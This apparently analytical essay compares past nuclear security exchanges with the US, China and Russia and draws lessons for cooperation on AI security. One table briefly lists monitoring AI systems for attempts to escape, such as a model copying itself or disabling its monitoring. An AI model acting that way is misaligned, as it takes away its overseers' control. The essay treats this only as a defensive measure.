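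Yang advised Hecker that if he came as a scientist on his next trip, he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. As an official, he would have to go through the military commission in Beijing, and there should be "no mixing". Hecker went as a scientist that October and learned that the academy's director could approve foreign collaborations himself, as long as no foreign officials took part. The openness had limits, as the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur during the week of the visit, which Hecker did not know at the time.

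### A small programme under close supervision

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust. He also wanted to add civilian work for weapons institutes, protection of nuclear material and the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department limited the programme to arms control, nonproliferation and the protection of material. Other subjects could follow case by case.

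American scientists had to coordinate every exchange with a group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department brought in more of its laboratories, and China added civilian institutes. Hecker calls the bureaucracy "stifling" and says Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists because the bureaucracy kept anyone from following up the research topics they had discussed in 1994. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, is less critical. In her account, the exchanges were unofficial and no officials took part, so the programme drew its authority from the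 officials who supervised it.

China also limited the cooperation. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint experiment to record tremors from mining in both countries, which would help monitors distinguish these tremors from those of nuclear tests. China's test-site institute declined because the data might reveal the size of its past explosions. The weapons academy said the work was outside its remit. Two years later the test-site institute still had no permission to join any project.

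The programme was small, though neither Hecker nor Prindle gives a total cost. Prindle says that it had much less funding than the Russian programme and sent no money to China, since each side was supposed to contribute in kind. In its first two years, the US–China programme held five major workshops and some smaller meetings. Hu Side, the former director of the Chinese weapons academy, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

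Some of the meetings mattered more than their size suggests. In August 1997 Sandia and Los Alamos ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help a government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people from the academy traveled 28 hours to attend, and in the same week China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports. Officials had timed the workshop to fit with government talks on the subject, so it is very unlikely to have caused the new rules, but it showed the Chinese scientists a role they could claim at home. One of the academy's representatives said of its expertise that "the government has to listen to us". The American embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

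### The demonstration in Beijing

The main project was a week-long demonstration of material protection, control and accounting in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. It was meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers how separate technologies could work together as one system. Beforehand, scientists from both countries held workshops in the United States and spent time in each other's laboratories, writing the technical specifications together. They also compiled a glossary because the two sides did not share a technical vocabulary.

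The system protected a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. China provided the building, the material and the instruments for measuring it without opening or damaging it. The United States provided intrusion sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software for measuring and accounting for the material. Scientists from the Chinese weapons academy took part, but they met at a civilian institute, which meant they did not have to open their own facilities. An AI version might be a mock data centre holding only a model that anyone can download.

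Prindle lists what the two sides wanted to do next. Starting in November 1998, Sandia and the weapons academy would adapt an American system for tracking nuclear material in transit. The civilian institute suggested putting remote monitors on a small neutron generator to demonstrate how one might monitor fissile material production. The weapons academy wanted joint work on risk assessment, which it could apply to power plants and waste disposal. The two Chinese institutes were also discussing whether to install a modern protection system at a working nuclear site.

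This last step would have been the important one. The Russian programme also began with pilot projects at research institutes, then upgraded dozens of sites. The work with China's weapons laboratories did not go beyond the demonstration.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, with the Democrat Norman Dicks as ranking member. It first investigated whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles, and that October it extended the inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, a warhead carried by American submarines, and some information about six other warheads.

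The committee finished a classified report in January 1999, concluding that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. In March the *New York Times* ran a long story about Chinese spying at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker calls Lee's security violations egregious.

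A more measured assessment appeared in April. Clinton (1999) confirmed in *Statement on the Damage Assessment Concerning China's Acquisition of Nuclear Weapons Information* that the House committee had itself asked for it. Intelligence agencies and the nuclear laboratories wrote it, and a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it. The key findings, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, were that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs.

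Hecker attributes these findings to the Jeremiah panel alone, but CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) describes the panel's members as reviewers. The espionage finding is harder to dismiss because both the agencies and the outside experts supported it. They also thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and they saw no sign yet that the stolen data had improved China's deployed forces. The panel recommended a separate study of contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons scientists. It said these contacts could help with weapons safety, command and control, and nonproliferation, and warned that the United States should not lose those benefits in its concern to protect secrets. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) complained that June that the political "firestorm" had overshadowed the whole assessment.

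Scholars at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation published a harsher critique that December. They found that the Cox Report got some important facts wrong and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. The report's readers could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from open publications. Hecker joined the same centre in 2005, so his praise for the critique carries limited independent weight.

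Nobody has publicly shown that the exchanges leaked secrets, though that does not prove they didn't. Livermore's reply, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), denied that American and Chinese weapons scientists had met without supervision, and said that "elaborate controls" had been in place from the start. The W88 information cannot have leaked through the workshops, because the informant came forward in 1995 and the workshops began in 1996. The dates do not rule out a leak during the earlier visits.

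Supervision had kept the programme narrow but did little to protect it. The programme ended when American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact and the Chinese government then cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. A security exchange on AI would be vulnerable in the same way. If Chinese hackers stole an American company's model weights during the exchange, Congress might well shut the exchange down, even if the theft was unrelated.

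### General Qian's two conditions

By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, the head of the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, wrote to China to propose resuming cooperation. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing. Hu also wanted to resume cooperation, and was particularly interested in preventing terrorism at the 2008 Olympics. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, insisted on a new American letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

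Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree that the cooperation had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial, because the Cox Report had convinced too many officials that only China had gained. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Hu explained to Hecker why Qian would not give way. Most Chinese people had known little about their country's nuclear weapons programme until their own media reported the American accusations, and many believed the accusations. Even family and friends suspected scientists whom the state regarded as heroes of stealing their achievements. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals. Qian and Hu had both suffered personally, and a letter saying only that the exchanges were legal would not have countered the suggestion that China had taken from them without contributing anything.

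Hecker is the only witness to most of this, and he heard about the humiliation from people with an interest in the outcome. Still, their behaviour fits the explanation, since the weapons academy gave up contacts it wanted over a phrase that Washington could have conceded without spending money or revealing secrets. Russia in 1992 was not in a position to hold out like this.

Barack Obama said during the 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the laboratory exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, proposed restarting with less sensitive work that both sides considered useful, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The exchanges between the weapons laboratories have never resumed.

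### What the civilian agencies still achieved

Cooperation moved to China's civilian nuclear agencies, and the Chinese participants had explicit instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". The first large result was a second demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 2005. Hecker dates it to May, but his earlier report with Larry Brandt and the institute's own records give October. Arian Pregenzer adds in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011) that the two sides assessed the physical protection of two working facilities at the institute and built an outdoor test field for sensors. Workshops followed on how to define the threat a site must withstand, find its weak points and address threats from insiders.

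Before the Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities on eight sites (seven by Pregenzer's count) that held radioactive material totaling 7 million curies. They also removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. A thief could have used such sources in a dirty bomb, which spreads contamination with ordinary explosives, but not in a nuclear weapon. The Games gave both governments a fixed deadline and a threat that neither had reason to see as aimed at the other.

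Although Hu had raised the Olympics himself, Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem. It took several visits and workshops for the Americans to persuade them otherwise. Two states may therefore need to compare their views of nuclear terrorism before they can agree on how to guard against it, and the same may be true of theft or misuse of AI.

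The largest result was the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing. Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao announced the plan in 2010, and the two governments signed a memorandum in January 2011. According to *Defense, Energy Experts Aid China's Nuclear Security* (2011), they agreed to share the cost. Experts from both countries designed the centre together, drawing heavily on Sandia's facilities for testing security equipment. It opened in March 2016 to train staff, test technology and exchange good practice for China and the rest of Asia. At a Carnegie Endowment (2012) event during the planning, an American participant said the Chinese had developed a strong stake in it. In Russia, by contrast, American auditors had repeatedly asked whether upgrades would last once American money stopped.

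China-US Focus noted that distrust kept cooperation out of the military sector, which probably held most of China's fissile material. In his memoir, Hecker says he believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institute. But he also admits that Americans do not know how much the defence complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it, which makes his belief about the military sites uncertain.

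Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped. NTI (2026) says that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, held a Track II dialogue, a meeting of non-official experts, at the Center of Excellence with two Chinese organisations. The experts discussed using AI to guard nuclear sites, for example by detecting intruders, as well as new types of reactor and norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. This group has met several times since 2018, which suggests that expert contact can survive without official cooperation, although it cannot upgrade security at nuclear sites.

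### What China wanted instead of money

China's nuclear scientists mainly wanted to learn. Hecker thinks they cared less about particular American weapons than about how American laboratories recruited people, ran experiments and checked their computer codes (the "how" rather than the "what", in his words), because specific information soon goes out of date. When he proposed new work on terrorism and nuclear materials in 2004, Hu replied that these subjects mattered but were not the academy's main job. The academy wanted to collaborate on basic science, which Hu openly said would improve China's research more cheaply.

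Hecker offers this partly as a defence against the charge of theft, but it also supports his critics. If knowing how to run a weapons laboratory stays useful longer than a stolen design, teaching it may help a rival more than the theft would. He believes the academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. The official programme never covered weapons science, and much of the learning came through open publications and Chinese scientists who had trained in the West. Still, the exchanges carried a real risk, and Hecker concedes that China had more to learn from them than Russia did.

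Standing at home and abroad also mattered. In *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policymaking*, Wen Hsu (1999) describes how a small group of Chinese arms control experts gained influence at home because they understood both the technology and the strategy. Exchanges with American laboratories were one source of that expertise. In 1997, Chinese institutes were also competing for the technical roles that new treaties would create. Abroad, a modern nuclear security system helped China look like a responsible nuclear state, and the Center of Excellence later allowed it to train its neighbours.

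China's weapons institutes had also been working with Russia's since about 1992, on scientific subjects closer to weapons than anything Washington would approve. A Chinese letter from 2020 describes that cooperation as continuing. Hecker pieced this together from conversations and Russian publications, so the details are thin, but it suggests that American restrictions limited what China learned from Americans more than what it learned overall. Because of the restrictions, the United States also lost one of its few views inside China's weapons complex.

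A rival that does not need aid must therefore gain something else from cooperating, and it may want exactly what the other side is afraid to share. Chinese AI developers would probably learn more from hearing how American laboratories train their models than from advice on locks and access controls. An American government would refuse to discuss training and offer the security advice, a choice much like the State Department's in 1994. The Chinese side might accept, but the offer would give it little reason to put up with suspicion or insult.

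Later work at Stanford suggests a narrower kind of exchange. From 2014 to 2020, American and Chinese nuclear experts studied terrorism, smuggling and North Korea's nuclear programme together. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, explain that by then China could build whatever security systems it considered essential, so there was little point in demonstrating equipment. Instead, the participants used risk analysis and talked through simulated attacks to work out what the threats were and what a security system had to achieve. This also largely avoided American worries about giving away technology. American and Chinese AI experts could use the same method to study how a criminal group might steal a model, without revealing how their own data centres are defended.

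## Four cases of sharing nuclear security technology compared

In 1982 and again in the early 1990s, China asked the United States for permissive action links, the code locks for nuclear weapons, and the United States refused both times. Yet in the early 1960s, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, it had shared the basic idea of these locks with the Soviet Union.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great powers, tried to explain such differences in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). Ding asks when a state will share technology that protects a rival's nuclear weapons against accidents, theft or unauthorised launch. The study uses interviews and archives to compare four American decisions. In all four the United States had a reason to share, because a stolen warhead or an unauthorised launch could harm Americans whoever owned the weapon. But the cases differed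 greatly in how complex the technology was and how well the engineers knew each other.

| Recipient | Years | Technology | Ties between the engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic idea of code locks | Almost none | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex locks and related techniques | Visits, but little joint engineering | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex locks and related techniques | Almost none | Withheld |
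| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex warhead safety and monitoring techniques | Close | Shared |

### Simple locks and complex ones

The first American locks were simple enough that John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, could describe them in a speech at a symposium in Michigan in December 1962. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, said that once you had the concept, "a 12-year-old could comprehend the mechanics within minutes". Soviet engineers could use the idea to design locks for their own weapons without installing anything made in America, and the United States revealed almost nothing about its warheads.

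Later locks were harder to share because designers built them deep into the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them. An engineer who explains why such a lock resists tampering must also explain part of the weapon around it. The recipient's engineers would have to describe their own warhead before anyone could help them fit the lock. The work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down, so drawings would not be enough.

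Recipients also worry that a complex foreign device might contain a back door. Pakistan, for example, suspected that American locks could include a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. Its engineers could have ruled this out only by understanding the device completely, which the Americans would not have wanted. If a country shares a simple idea instead, the recipient builds the lock itself and doesn't have to worry about a back door.

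Ding therefore expects states to share simple safety technology even with enemies, but to share complex technology only when the engineers already trust each other. Engineers who know each other well can help without disclosing much. For instance, American scientists could tell Russian colleagues that an approach would not work without saying what the United States had done instead. Such a hint is useful only if the listener has enough experience to interpret it and believes the speaker is being honest.

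American and Chinese engineers had not reached this point. The Americans were unsure how to discuss their current locks without revealing too much about their warheads, and Ding attributes this partly to the lack of earlier joint work. Clyde Layne, of Sandia National Laboratories, recalled that the Chinese scientists had confused the locks with a different technique.

Pakistan's engineers had even less contact with American ones. The United States secretly helped Pakistan guard its weapons, as the *New York Times* reported in 2007, but it withheld the locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), which applies the history of these locks to AI, gives a different reason for the refusal. American policymakers feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, which could have increased the overall danger.

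### How the engineers came to trust each other

Russia is the only case in which complex technology was transferred, so the theory depends heavily on what happened there. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) presents the recollections of 22 American and Russian participants. Nearly all of them are proud of the work, and some were describing events more than twenty years old, but the source at least includes firsthand Russian accounts.

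Several participants trace the trust back to 1988, when Soviet and American scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Evgeny Avrorin, of the Russian weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, remembers that the Soviet side feared the measuring cables might pick up electromagnetic signals containing secret information, and at first could not explain this concern without giving some of the secret away. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need.

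In 1992 the same laboratories began working together under Nunn-Lugar, on containers for parts of dismantled warheads. That December Rady Ilkaev, from the weapons laboratory at Sarov, suggested that some cooperation on dismantling the warheads themselves might help, if both sides managed it carefully. The US government was slow to answer. Sandia set up its own $1 million account and, with the State Department's approval, began holding seminars with the Russians. By the end of September 1993 the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

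CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes how U.S. and Russian laboratories discussed sensitive but unclassified matters while their governments prepared for formal talks. The formal talks took only three short rounds in 1994. In December the two governments signed the agreement on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which covered technical information about protecting warheads from accidents and theft.

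At a 2000 workshop in Sarov on dismantling warheads, Livermore specialists explained how they used a solvent to remove explosive stuck to other warhead components. A Russian specialist said that the United States "has given us a gift". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, the two countries also carried out more than 36 counterterrorism projects under the agreement after the September 2001 attacks.

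The laboratories also worked on AMIS, an automated system that monitored the condition of each warhead in its container, in storage or on the move. Sandia was developing its own system, the T-1, at about the same time. Each side sent its system to the other for testing, and the tests showed that both worked and did much the same job. A much larger follow-up project, TOBOS, then tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a Russian defence ministry research centre near St Petersburg. Andrey Sviridov, who worked on the project in Moscow, says the ministry later introduced some of the technology at its own facilities.

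These details make the Russian case slightly less clear-cut than Ding's comparison suggests. Sviridov describes AMIS as a Russian design, while Greg Mann of Sandia says that the two laboratories established it jointly. On either account, the United States did not simply hand over a finished American device. The system also monitored a warhead inside a container, which is less intrusive than a lock built into the warhead. The case therefore shows that trusted engineers can cooperate on a complex and sensitive system, but not that the United States would have given Russian engineers its latest locks.

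Trust among engineers also had limits. After a meeting between the American energy secretary and the Russian minister of atomic energy, the Russians believed that the United States would supply them with modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, and a senior Energy Department official could not get the decision reversed. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the exchange in Washington, says that this remained a sore point for years. An exchange with China on AI security would presumably face a similar rule if it involved advanced chips.

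The agreement expired in 2005, according to the participants, although Ding's case runs to 2007 and Sandia was still winding up its projects in 2009. Some blame American demands for new liability terms and Russia's tighter security. But several Americans and some of the Russians think the exchange had lost its focus. After 2000 it expanded from safety and security into arms control and ways of checking that warheads had been dismantled, and more laboratories joined. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk recalls that the Russian authorities rejected joint computer modelling of dismantlement, and in 2003 told the scientists not to sign new contracts. The engineers still trusted each other then, but that was evidently not enough to keep the programme going once it moved into subjects their governments considered too sensitive.

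### A machine that answers only yes or no

Checking that a country has dismantled a warhead requires measuring the warhead's plutonium, but the radiation that identifies plutonium also reveals its exact composition. Russia kept some of this information secret. American and Russian engineers therefore developed information barriers, equipment that measures a secret object and reveals only whether it meets agreed conditions.

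The Russian version, called AVNG, was the work of the Sarov laboratory, which built it under a contract with Los Alamos, as Livke, Bulatov and colleagues explain. It had one detector for neutrons and another for gamma rays, both inside a shielded room. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list the three questions that it answered about a sealed container:

- Is there plutonium inside?
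- Is there more than 2 kilograms of it?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1?

The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 matters because plutonium made for weapons contains relatively little plutonium-240. Inside the information barrier, a computer compares each measurement with its threshold and converts it to a yes or no. *The Attribute Measurement Technique* describes the final stage, a data barrier that lets only these signals reach the display, usually as green and red lights. A container with 2.1 kilograms of weapons plutonium would therefore produce the same three green lights as one with 5 kilograms, because both exceed the mass threshold.

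The two sides must fix the thresholds in advance. If inspectors could choose a new one for each measurement, they could ask whether the mass was above 4 kilograms, then above 2 or 6, and so on. Each answer would halve the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow it by a factor of about a thousand, enough to reveal the secret mass.

The barrier protects the host, but inspectors see only coloured lights on a machine that the host built and could have rigged. The engineers' main answer was to give AVNG two modes. In secure mode it showed only the lights. In open mode it also showed the full measurements, so inspectors could compare the lights with material they already knew. Open mode worked only with containers carrying special grooves that marked their contents as unclassified.

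In June 2009 the Sarov laboratory demonstrated the system over three days. The American observers could not enter the secure area, so they sat in a conference room, followed the work by telephone and watched videos of it each afternoon. To check that the videos were genuine, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on screen. They also asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular times, and once chose which plutonium sample the machine would measure next.

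The lights were correct every time, including for a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. To test secure mode, the operators filled in the groove on one container so that the machine would treat it as secret. The system also shut itself down properly when they opened a door, cut the power or pressed the emergency stop. But the test was easier than it could have been. The laboratory had prepared a fourth plutonium sample, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it. Its mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of about 0.10 were right at two of the thresholds.

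The United States demonstrated its own information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in 2000. The visitors chose a sample for the Americans to measure again, and according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the hosts showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. Neither government has used such equipment to check a real agreement. Paul White of Los Alamos, a participant in the roundtable, says the techniques "remain on the shelf". Newer research relies on cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a protocol that could extend to the shorter-range weapons that treaties have left outside formal verification.

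Information barriers reduce how much trust two states need, but the states still need some. Engineers had set out the general requirements for AVNG by 2001, but building and demonstrating it took until 2009, even though many of the people involved had known each other since the early 1990s.

### Political cost and proliferation risk

Ding tests the theory against two other explanations. One is that leaders share less when helping a rival would hurt them politically at home. This fits the Soviet case poorly, because the United States shared the idea of the locks with the Soviet Union during the worst years of the Cold War. It also doesn't easily explain why Pakistan did not get the locks, even though it became an American partner against terrorism after September 2001.

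The other explanation is proliferation risk. A government might withhold safety technology because sharing it could help a new nuclear state deploy its weapons, or suggest that the world had accepted them. This fits Pakistan, which tested its first weapons in 1998 and which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power. It also fits the decisions to share with Moscow, which already had a huge arsenal. But China had been testing weapons since 1964, and the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power. Proliferation risk therefore cannot easily explain why the United States refused to help China, unless officials feared that it would pass the technology on.

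Ding's theory explains all four outcomes in the same way. The participants' accounts also support it, because they show the proposed mechanism at work. Russian engineers, for example, describe how years of meetings taught them what they could safely discuss, which a table of cases and outcomes could not show.

Still, political difficulty and proliferation risk together could also explain all four cases. Sharing an idea in a speech carries little political risk, which may be why the Kennedy administration was able to do it. Helping China was politically difficult in the 1990s even before the Cox Report, and Pakistan was a proliferation problem. Helping Russia had the support of both presidents. Ding's explanation is simpler, but four cases are too few to rule this one out.

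One detail of the Chinese case counts against Ding's claim that simple technology can be shared without trust. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who visited China's nuclear sites, says that the Chinese asked for help with older locks in the early 1990s. If Ding is right, the United States should have been willing to help, but it refused. Domestic politics seems a better explanation for the refusal, though the Chinese may have wanted detailed engineering advice, since the basic idea had been public for thirty years.

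Trust is also hard to separate from the other ways Russia's case differed. Its laboratories badly needed money. Yuri Barmakov, who ran one of them, admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" first drew it in, although Voznyuk insists that economic reasons were not the main ones. The American and Russian weapons programmes were also at a similar level. Olga Vorontsova of Sarov says that early contacts reassured the Russians that neither side had a critical design advantage. China had more to learn, so the Americans had more reason to be careful.

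Trust also depended on politics. American and Russian engineers got to know each other because their governments let them meet repeatedly. In the Chinese case, the officials supervising the exchanges kept American scientists from following up many of their contacts. The lack of trust there resulted partly from the political caution that Ding treats as a rival explanation.

The four cases show that a state can share a simple safety idea despite hostility. They also make it plausible that sharing complex technology requires a long period of joint work first, although the only positive example had several other advantages. With only four cases, all of them American decisions, we can't tell how often trust leads to sharing.

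### Sorting AI security measures

Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology is useful for AI because many security measures have one part that can be shared as an idea and another that would expose the developer if shared. The table sorts some of these measures on this basis.

| Measure | What could pass as an idea | What would expose a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Which jobs need checks, and how often to repeat them | Who has access, and what their checks found |
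| Limits on who can reach model weights | Keep the group small and require two people to approve any copy | The software that enforces the limits, and where the weights are |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, and how soon to report it | Details of a weakness that the developer has not fixed |
| Limits on outgoing data | Cap the amount that can leave the servers holding the weights | The layout of the network, and how the cap works |
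| Detecting intruders | Run regular mock attacks | Alarm settings, and the attacks that got through |
| Watching AI systems for attempts to escape | Check whether a model tries to copy itself or disable its monitoring | The monitoring system, and what it misses |

Staff vetting, access limits and incident reporting are the easiest practices to share. A Chinese company does not need to see an American company's servers to understand why two people should approve any copying of a model's weights. It can also write its own rules, which removes the fear of a back door. Large companies in both countries probably know most of these practices already, so sharing them would help mainly by giving each government a reason to expect the same standard from its own companies.

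Intruder detection and the monitoring of AI systems are closer to the modern lock. Their details depend on how each company runs its models, and a rival's intelligence service could use those details to plan a theft. Engineers could still demonstrate these measures in a mock data centre, much as AVNG's open mode worked with unclassified plutonium. Vorontsova says that the warhead exchange divided information into three categories: what the two sides could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could discuss, and what anyone could know. An AI exchange would need similar categories before its first meeting, and the companies would have to help draw them up because they know which details are sensitive.

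RAND also favours non-technical subjects, partly because technical safety work can also make AI more capable. It suggests discussing how to manage risks, where to draw red lines for dangerous behaviour, and how to report incidents. The United States might be able to learn from China about incident reporting. By January 2025 China had three regulations on AI systems, all requiring some form of reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. Learning from China would make the exchange more equal, which mattered to both Russia and China in the nuclear programmes.

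The drawback of RAND's advice is that if the two sides discuss only frameworks and definitions, their security engineers will not build the kind of working relationships that made the warhead exchange possible. RAND hopes that early contact will make deeper cooperation easier later, but the Russian engineers learned to trust the Americans by designing containers and running tests with them. Joint mock attacks on a harmless system would probably build more trust than further meetings on principles, and would still reveal little.

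AI security engineers can also publish their designs for anyone to examine, which nuclear engineers could not do. Between 1997 and 2000, the US standards agency ran an open contest to find a new encryption method. Entrants from 12 countries submitted 15 designs, and outside experts broke several of them before a Belgian entry won. Companies around the world now use it because they can study the method and write their own software. An openly published tool for protecting model weights could win acceptance the same way, without either government needing to trust the other.

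A public standard is not always safe, though. In 2006 the same agency approved a random number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted. Researchers showed how a back door in it could work, and in 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that it had one. Chinese engineers would therefore have good reason to be wary if the American government offered them security software.

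### How far the broader lessons hold

Supporters of cooperation on AI draw lessons from the Russian and Chinese exchanges and from civilian examples such as encryption standards. They recommend starting with threats from third parties, such as terrorists and criminals, and with models below the frontier. They also want researchers to build relationships early and governments to approve the topics in advance.

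The cases give some support to the lesson about third parties. Protecting nuclear material from thieves was the most productive subject in both Russia and China, and the warhead exchange ran into trouble as it moved towards arms control. But the United States withheld the locks from Pakistan, even though both countries feared terrorists and the locks would have helped to stop one from using a stolen weapon. A third-party threat gives two rivals a reason to talk, but they still have to work out what they can safely share.

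The evidence for starting below the frontier is weaker. It comes largely from the encryption contest, which produced a method for ordinary commercial and government use, while the most secret American communications kept separate systems. None of the entries came from China or Russia, so the contest provides little evidence about whether rivals will cooperate on less advanced technology. China's request for older locks is a closer comparison, and that request failed. Weaker models may still be a sensible place to start because a leak would do less harm, but even an exchange limited to older models could face political opposition at home.

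Some supporters also suggest that cooperation is easier when one country has a large lead. They cite Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States led from 1964. Intelsat shared its ground station designs widely, and by 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using its stations. The United States kept close control of the launch sites, which could also have served missile programmes. The American lead helped with Intelsat because the useful part of the technology was separate from the dangerous part. The same lead made nuclear exchanges with China harder, because the Americans thought China would gain more from them than the United States would. AI seems closer to the nuclear case, as the same model weights can be used for medical care or for hacking.

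The lesson about early relationships has the best support, at least for complex technology. The difficulty is getting the right people to meet. American and Chinese AI researchers read each other's papers, and many have studied at the same universities. But security engineers are the ones who would have to work together on protecting model weights, and their employers have good reasons to keep them away from foreign competitors.

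## When protecting a rival's AI assets serves a state's own interest

Engineers may find a security measure they can share without giving away secrets, but their government still needs a reason to share it. In 1991 the reason was plain, because a warhead stolen in Russia could have exploded in an American city. An AI model stolen from a Chinese company could also do harm in the United States, and vice versa. But this risk justifies helping only if the harm prevented outweighs what the helper gives up.

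### The sum a helper has to do

In symbols, help pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C + A

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a theft without help, and p₁ is the chance with it. H is the harm a theft would do to the helper. C is the yearly cost of the help, and A is the value of the advantage the helper gives away each year, which could include technical knowledge or lost intelligence. H excludes harm to other countries because the question is whether help serves the helper's own interest.

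Suppose, using invented numbers, that help cuts the yearly chance of theft from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and that a theft would cost the helper $200 billion. The expected gain is 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion a year. If the help costs $0.5 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the advantage given away is worth less than $3.5 billion.

This assumes that thieves who fail cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If they can in a share s of cases, the left side shrinks to (p₀ − p₁) × (1 − s) × H. When s is 0.9, the gain falls to $0.4 billion, and help costs more than it saves even if the helper gives away nothing. The table uses the same invented figures, in billions of dollars a year.

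| Chance that thieves find the capability elsewhere | Gain from help | Largest advantage worth giving away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | None |

Plutonium belongs near the top of this table because thieves who failed to steal it from one Russian site could not make their own and had few other places to try. For AI, s may be the most important number in the calculation.

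The estimate should also exclude any reduction in the chance of theft that the rival would have achieved unaided. Russia would probably have done little in 1992, but China can pay for its own security. If China would have cut the chance from 4 to 3 per cent anyway, the help accounts only for the remaining percentage point, and the gain is $2 billion instead of $4 billion. China's own efforts would probably still leave a gap in security, because a company protects its weights according to what it would lose from a theft, and most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, many of them abroad.

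The recipient also has to weigh the security it gains against the secrets it exposes, and it may suspect the helper's motives, as Primakov did in 1992. Cooperation requires both states to expect a net benefit at the same time.

### Whether guarded weights would have stopped recent attacks

Cyberattacks in the second half of 2026 offer a first test of how easily attackers can find a substitute for a stolen model. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking software is easy to get and works with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have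 prevented nearly all of the attacks.

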